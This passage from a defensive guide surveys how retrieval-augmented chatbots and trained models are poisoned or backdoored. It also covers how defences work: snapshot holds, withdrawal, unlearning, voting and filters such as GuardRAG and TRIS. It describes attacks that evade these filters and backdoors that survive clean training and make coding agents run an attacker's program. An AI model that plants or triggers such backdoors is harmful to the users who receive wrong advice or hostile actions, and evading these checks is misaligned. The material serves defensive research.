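Wikimedia could copy the articles, hold the snapshot for a day, and apply any corrections before publishing it. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and about 90% within a day, so the share of bad edits left in the published snapshot would fall from about half to about a tenth. Wikimedia should apply only trusted moderators' changes during the hold, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

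NSA recommends both measures and any other reasonable way to lengthen the time an attacker must keep control of a page. All of them depend on someone noticing the bad edit. An attacker can choose a rarely visited article or a language with few moderators, use several accounts to restore the edit, or make a change that looks correct to a human reader.

The support department could apply the same idea to its internal wiki by indexing only page versions that have gone a day without further edits. The wiki's owner would need a way to release urgent corrections sooner.

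### Withdrawing items through lineage

Some harmful items will pass every check, and staff will find out only when a customer complains. They then have to find the passage that caused the wrong answer. If the system logs the passages it retrieves for each question, they may have only five to read.

Software can help with longer lists. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools on three small models. RAGForensics starts from a known wrong answer and uses a language model to find the passages that support it. It detected 85–99% of the attacks. TRACE, the paper's own tool, doesn't need the wrong answer. It looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across several passages, and it detected 95–100% of the attacks at its most sensitive setting.

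At a more balanced setting, TRACE raised a false alarm on 13% of ordinary questions and on 39% of a small set of questions where several clean passages supported the same correct answer. It would also miss a single planted passage, because even the most sensitive setting requires the same words to appear in at least three passages.

Once staff have found one bad passage, lineage lets them withdraw related ones without rebuilding the index. In a test in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, withdrawal by item, batch or source removed all the planted content, but the amount of clean content lost differed widely:

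| What staff withdraw | When it makes sense | Clean content lost in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Single items | One forum post is wrong | 0% |
| A batch | An intruder altered one of the supplier's deliveries | About 43% |
| A whole source | The fan site has been altering its pages for months | About 83% |

Withdrawing single items looks best in the table, but it works only if staff have identified every bad item. The researchers advise choosing the narrowest scope that the evidence supports. Early in an investigation, the evidence may not yet support a narrow scope. Hiding is easy to reverse, so the department can reasonably hide a whole source for a day and then restore the items that prove clean.

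A withdrawal also has to cover everything the software made from the item, including summaries and the agent's saved notes. Louck's tests showed that paraphrasing can make it impossible to trace a note to its origin, so staff should also review notes the agent saved on the same subject while the bad item was visible.

### Hidden items and old backups

Hiding an item doesn't delete it. Its vector stays in the index, and the software removes it from the results after each search. If many of the top results are hidden, too few may be left for the model. In the researchers' tests, 30% of the store was hidden and the search fetched twice as many candidates as it needed. Too few results were left in 0.7% of searches when the hidden items were scattered at random, and in 8% when they were concentrated on certain subjects, as they would be after withdrawing the coffee machine forum. Fetching four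 times as many candidates as needed solved the problem in these tests, but the software then has more results to check after each search.

The flag protects only searches that check it. A second program that reads the vector database directly would still find the withdrawn passages.

Restoring a backup can undo a withdrawal. If the department withdraws the fan site's pages in June, then restores its May backup after a disk failure in July, the pages return, still marked as trusted. Running the backup through the gateway again may not catch them, because they passed its checks the first time.

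The design therefore keeps a tombstone for each withdrawn item, a small record that the item must not come back. Staff must keep the tombstones as long as any backup or exported copy exists, and the software must apply them before a restored index is used to answer questions. The researchers did not test restoring a backup.

The tombstone can also stop a crawler from bringing the page back the next night. But if the tombstone identifies the page by its hash, changing a single comma lets the page through, so the owner should also suspend the source.

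Reliably hiding a document that gives the wrong descaling interval is enough to protect customers, but if someone indexed the salary spreadsheet by mistake, the company needs to delete every copy. NSA advises companies to erase drives that held AI data securely, for example by overwriting the data, before reusing or discarding them.

### Retraining a model

Quarantining a document does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. The developer can retrain the model without the document, train the model further on clean data, or try unlearning, which adjusts the trained model's weights to undo the effect of particular training items.

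Retraining works if the developer has found all the planted items. Any that remain can plant the behaviour again (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, where 1% of the training data was manipulated, removing 80% of the manipulated items before retraining did not eliminate the effect.

As with filtering, the number left over probably matters more than the percentage found. If an attacker had planted 5,000 documents and the developer found 80% of them, the remainder would be

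5,000 × 0.2 = 1,000

or four times the 250 that were enough in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues. Provenance records help here because they let the developer discard everything from the same source, including documents that nobody recognised as planted.

### Training it further

Developers can train a model further on clean data without knowing what was planted, but the results vary. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining their language-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. With one way of mixing, the backdoor weakened faster at first than with another, but it was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

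In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents built on models that already contained a backdoor. Before any clean training, the attack succeeded in all 100 test cases. The table shows how many succeeded after clean training.

| Model size | After clean fine-tuning | After further reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
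| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 7 | 8 |

Reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises tasks and the training program rewards good results, removed almost none of the remaining backdoor. The researchers also strengthened the backdoor in advance to resist clean training, and in the 7-billion-parameter model the attack then succeeded in 76 cases even after both stages.

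In the agent experiment by Hu and colleagues, the backdoor's success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation. The rate jumped once clean fine-tuning had taught the model that format, so a developer who tests only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor. Hu and colleagues allowed 32 attempts per prompt and Zhan and colleagues allowed one, so their success rates are not comparable.

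### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to achieve the effect of retraining with a fraction of the computing power. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods under favourable conditions, giving each the complete list of poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing power of the original training. None matched retraining across the different attacks.

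Success depended on the kind of damage. One attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Continued training on the clean images, one of the eight methods, raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method usually failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. Gradient ascent, which reverses the training step to make the planted output less likely, lowered the image classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

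The researchers suggest that poisoned items move the weights further than ordinary items, and in directions that clean data doesn't affect. They checked this only on very simple models, but it fits the earlier observation that clean documents don't contain the trigger. Their language model was GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Tests can also mislead a developer about whether unlearning has worked. A common one estimates whether a given item was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it even though traces of the poison remained. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", explains that such tests fall short because an attacker plants a document to create a behaviour, and a model that can no longer repeat the document may still show that behaviour.

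Gradient ascent can also redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into complaints, orders and praise, but labels any complaint containing a trigger as praise. Gradient ascent can make the "praise" label less likely, but the classifier may then label those complaints as orders. In *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) instead train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. This reduced the redirection in their tests, but the developer must know the trigger or be able to reconstruct it.

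Other recent results are more encouraging. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tested gradient ascent on models that summarise text, with 10% of the data poisoned. Gradient ascent reversed about 85% of the behaviour change caused by the poisoning, and took minutes where retraining took several hours. *BackFlush* (2026) describes a method that adds extra data to a model and then removes its effect, which also removes existing backdoors. This reduced the attack success rate to about 1%.

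*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested, in 115 experiments, whether a developer can remove a backdoor by installing a second one with a known trigger and a harmless response, then unlearning it. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. In models with up to four backdoors, removing one known backdoor also removed 52 of the 60 others.

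In these experiments the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves, so they could use the trigger to check whether it was gone. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run that check. If the problem lies in the fine-tuning data, a company can avoid this uncertainty by fine-tuning the original base model again without the suspect source, which is affordable with a few thousand examples. If the problem lies in the pretraining data, the developer would have to train the base model again, so it is more likely to correct the training store for the next model and rely on further training or unlearning for the current one.

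## What checks at answer time can replace

Controls at entry take time and discard some useful text before anyone has asked a question. A company could instead admit everything and check only the passages the search returns. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *GuardRAG* that nobody can verify every document in a large or constantly changing corpus. Most documents never contribute to an answer, so checking them is wasted effort. A check at answer time can also take the question into account, and a live search allows no earlier check.

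How much work checking at answer time saves depends on the traffic. The coffee machine forum normally gets no more than 90 posts a night. If the chatbot answers 1,000 questions a day from ten passages each, that would mean checking 10,000 passages a day instead of 90 posts. For a corpus of millions of passages that receives a few hundred questions, checking at answer time takes far less work than checking every passage beforehand.

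### Voting on separate answers

In ordinary RAG the model reads all the passages together, so one persuasive passage can sway the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage or small group of passages separately and then combines the answers.

If there are only a few possible answers, the system can count votes. For free text, it extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing any passage.

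Suppose a customer asks how often to descale the machine. The outcome depends on how many honest passages give the interval:

| Retrieved passages | Votes for "three months" | Votes for "once a year" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, three of them planted; all seven honest ones give the interval | 7 | 3 | Correct answer |
| Ten, three of them planted; only two honest ones give the interval | 2 | 3 | Planted answer |
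| Five, all planted | 0 | 5 | Planted answer |

The last row is close to what happened in the PoisonedRAG experiments, where planted texts made up nearly all of the five retrieved passages, so no counting method could find a genuine majority. Fetching ten passages would give at best five genuine ones and five planted ones.

Voting does allow a formal guarantee. If the attacker can plant at most k′ passages, the winner among the honest passages is safe whenever

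votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > k′

because the attacker can add no more than k′ votes to the runner-up. Say k′ is three, four honest passages give three months, one quotes an old edition that said two months, and two give no interval. The lead is 4 − 1 = 3, which isn't enough. Planted votes for "once a year" would lose by four to three, but planted votes for the old edition would force a tie.

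This guarantee holds whatever the planted passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows the defence. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack and could guarantee correct answers to 38% under attack. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly without an attack and could guarantee none under attack. The main tests allowed for one planted passage in ten.

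Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that each passage must answer the question by itself, the search must find many such passages, and the model must run once for each. For example, if the manual gives different intervals for hard and soft water, and a town's website gives the hardness of its water, neither page alone tells a customer when to descale.

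A vote can also fail against a single planted document. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) tested a RobustRAG-style vote against a newer attack that plants one document per question, and the attack still succeeded 20–43% of the time, depending on the question set.

### Keeping the largest group that agrees

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also starts with a separate answer from each passage. A smaller model then compares the answers in pairs and marks contradictions. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties by choosing the set with the higher-ranked passages. The main model reads that set together, so it can still combine information from several passages.

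The researchers put a malicious instruction into one of ten passages and measured the share of correct answers on RealtimeQA with GPT-4o-mini:

| Method | No attack | Attack on the first passage | Attack on the tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

The theorem assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the passages, or two in ten, and that the smaller model rarely misjudges a contradiction. Even under these assumptions, it guarantees only that the risk shrinks as the number of passages grows, and it gives no figure for the risk with ten passages. If the smaller model never made a mistake, the method would tolerate an attacker who controlled any share below half.

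The theorem assumes a limit on how many passages the attacker controls, but not on where they rank. Rank matters more in a version for 50 passages, which draws 20 random pairs of passages and favours those at the top of the list. With the weights the researchers used, the first passage appears in about four of the 20 pairs and the last almost never appears. On Natural Questions, attacking the first passage lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 60.8%, while attacking the last had no effect.

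Trusting a document's rank makes sense for web search, where search companies have fought manipulation for more than two decades. It makes less sense for a company's vector search, which ranks documents by similarity and put the false forum post first. Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can manipulate rank.

Having several models vote doesn't help if they all read the same passages. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models from three vendors vote on the same passages, and found that agreement could reach 0.96 out of 1 while an attack using planted passages succeeded almost 99% of the time. On Natural Questions, the system coped only until about 21% of the passages were planted, although the researchers had expected it to cope as long as they were a minority.

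### Filtering the retrieved passages

GuardRAG looks for planted passages by their resemblance to one another. In 896 of 900 test cases, the texts an attacker had written for one question were closer to each other than to the honest passages. GuardRAG fetches ten passages instead of five, removes near-copies and groups the rest by their vectors. It then discards the group of three or more passages that scores highest for size, tightness and closeness to the question.

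With five planted texts per question from HotpotQA, this cut the attack success rate from 30% to 8% with GPT-4o and from 77% to 6% with the older Llama-2-13B. ReliabilityRAG did worse in the same test with GPT-4o, where attacks succeeded 16% of the time with three planted texts and 46% with five. Both counts exceed the number of planted texts its theorem covers.

GuardRAG never removes a group of only one or two texts, so a lone planted text stays in. It can also wrongly treat honest texts that agree with each other as an attack. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, without any planted texts, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. Three honest websites that explain in their own words why to descale every three months could have the same effect.

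ReliabilityRAG treats agreement among passages as a reason to trust them, while GuardRAG treats it as grounds for suspicion. The text alone can't show which is right, but a record of who wrote each passage often could.

An altered copy of the manual is also difficult to handle. GuardRAG treats two passages as copies if their cosine similarity is at least 0.98, and keeps the higher-ranked one. Changing a number in a passage barely changes its vector, so the filter would probably treat the genuine and altered descaling chapters as copies and might keep the altered one.

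TRIS, a filter from Bin Munir and colleagues, groups the passages using a second embedding model and keeps the largest group. It also discards passages that begin by repeating the question, as many planted texts do. Where the two checks disagree, a language model judges whether each passage contradicts what it learned in training. In this default setting, the attack success rate was 3% on Natural Questions, 14% on HotpotQA and 4% on MS-MARCO, compared with 64–87% without the filter. With the filter, accuracy on the three datasets was still 2, 16 and 6 percentage points lower, respectively, than without an attack.

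Those results used 50 passages per question. With only five, grouping was unreliable and attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time. The language model can also judge only topics covered in its training, and it gave no verdict on ten questions about later events.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, instead remove one passage at a time and see how the answer changes:

score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × fall in the model's uncertainty

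The second term counts only if removing the passage makes the model more certain. The software discards the passage with the highest score. For five passages, the model has to run six times.

They report that no attack succeeded in any completed run with this filter on Natural Questions, but they tested only false passages they had generated themselves. The formula suggests two weaknesses. If all five passages recommend descaling once a year, removing one changes nothing. If only one forum post explains how to free the water tank, removing it changes the answer most, so the software may discard the one useful passage.

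### Attackers who know the defence

Three of these defences have been tested against attackers who adapt to them. Each cell gives the attack success rate without the defence, then with it.

| Defence and question set | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| GuardRAG, HotpotQA | 77% → 6% | 77% → 23% |
| TRIS, Natural Questions | 67% → 3% | 45% → 32%, or 15% if the language model judges every passage |
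| TriShieldRAG, Natural Questions | 79% → 1% | 56% → 62% |

Against GuardRAG, the attacker wrote 15 texts per question and used the filter's responses to choose five that the filter would not group together. Against TRIS, the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it. A language model that judged every passage caught many of those texts but added 16–19 seconds per question.

TriShieldRAG screens documents at ingestion, reranks them at retrieval and then takes the three-model vote. When the attacker stopped repeating the question in the planted documents and gave each one a plausible title, all 500 passed the ingestion screen. Reranking and the vote then gave no protection. This result counts against entry filters that look for suspicious wording as much as against checks at answer time.

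*Cordon-MAS* (2026) also warns that filters are fragile against attackers who optimise their texts to evade them. In the design Mohanty and colleagues describe, the model that writes the answer never reads the retrieved text. One agent turns the documents into short claims, another checks the claims against each other, and only confirmed claims reach the answering model. This removes persuasive wording, but "descale once a year" is already a short claim, so whether it is confirmed still depends on what the other documents say.

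### What the success rates measure

In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 118 papers on RAG defences by what their experiments measured. Attack success rate was the most common measure, but a low rate could mean that the system ignored a planted instruction or kept personal data secret. Pathmanathan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the search returns a planted document, whatever the model then outputs.

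Of the 118 papers, 108 (92%) reported that their defence improved protection. The survey rated only 48 as low concern for how they tested against adaptive attacks. It rated 72 as serious concern for how they handled uncertainty, because they gave single figures without error ranges or statistical tests. Researchers nearly always tested their own defences.

Even with identical answers, the scoring rule can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, scored the same saved answers in two ways. One rule counted any answer that contained the attacker's wrong answer. The other had a language model judge whether the answer endorsed it. With one planted passage per question, the results for 100 questions from Natural Questions were:

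| Defence | Contains the wrong answer | Endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A version of RobustRAG | 42 | 20 |
| A version of TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

An answer such as "one post says once a year, but the manual says three months" counts as a successful attack under the first rule, though it would help the customer. Most published success rates for PoisonedRAG-style attacks use that rule, including those for GuardRAG and TRIS.

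Dahal and Xiong also found that a defence can cause errors. On HotpotQA, the version of TrustRAG they tested removed the wrong answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When the researchers read all 40 pairs of responses, they confirmed 16 of the improvements and six of the new errors. Telling the model to beware of unreliable evidence increased the number of questions on which it endorsed the wrong answer from 35 to 61. A detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks that used one planted passage, but none that used five, when every retrieved passage could be planted.

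### Limiting what retrieved text can trigger

Designers can also assume that a system will sometimes retrieve bad text, and restrict what that text can make an agent do. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a version of Biba's rules with two levels, trusted and untrusted. The agent may always use harmless tools, but it may use tools with serious consequences only while everything it has read is trusted.

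Under that rule, reading one forum post would stop the agent from ordering a part for the rest of the session. Simon Willison's dual-model pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, avoids this. One model has the tools but never sees untrusted text, while a second model reads the text but has no tools.

Suppose a customer emails to move a repair appointment. The first model plans the steps: get the new date from the email, check the technician's calendar and book the visit. The second model finds the date and stores it in a variable, which the first can pass to the calendar without reading it. An instruction in the email to issue a €500 refund therefore can't reach the refund tool. But if the email gives the wrong date, the agent will still book it.

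*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes controlling where data goes from ensuring that the agent's judgement is sound. It illustrates the second with an agent that reviews a scientific paper and should base its verdict only on content relevant to the task. That condition would rule out flattery hidden in the reviewed paper, but not a false descaling interval, because the interval is relevant to the customer's question. Limits on actions therefore protect refunds and orders but not advice, as in Louck's tests.

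### What still has to happen at entry

The software can wait to resolve contradictions between passages until answer time, when the question determines which ones matter. It can also decide then whether to allow an action. With both checks in place, the gateway can be less strict with tier 4 posts that don't concern safety, such as the one about the water tank.

These later checks still need information that the gateway has to record when data arrives. A system that takes a vote among sources needs a record of which websites have the same owner, or one attacker can cast several votes. Limits on actions need a trust label that the text can't change. The gateway also has to look for hidden text in a PDF before conversion removes the evidence, and staff can't withdraw a supplier's delivery later if nobody recorded what was in it. The source owner's duties also remain the same, since checking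 ten passages won't reveal that a forum has lost its moderators.

Access permissions also have to take effect before the search returns anything. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which a system that fetched passages first and checked permissions afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of the basic queries. Building the permissions into the database search avoided this.

Checks at answer time can replace almost none of the checks on training data. The model answers without retrieving the documents it learned from, so there are no passages to compare, filter or label. Bin Munir and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned training data from what TRIS covers. A model that has learned the wrong descaling interval could even make the filter worse by rejecting the correct manual because it contradicts what the model learned.

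Voting has a counterpart in training called deep partition aggregation, which partly inspired Pathmanathan and colleagues' method. The developer splits the training data, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers by vote. If 250 planted documents were split among 50 models, each model would learn from about five, probably too few to create the behaviour. But each would also learn from only a fiftieth of the clean text, and the developer would have to run all 50 models to answer a question.

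Limits on actions can still restrain a backdoored model, as long as they don't depend only on trust labels. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, an ordinary file path could make an agent download and run an attacker's program. If the path came from the user's request, everything would be labeled "trusted" and the agent could run the program. A rule requiring human approval for every downloaded program would apply regardless of what the model had learned.
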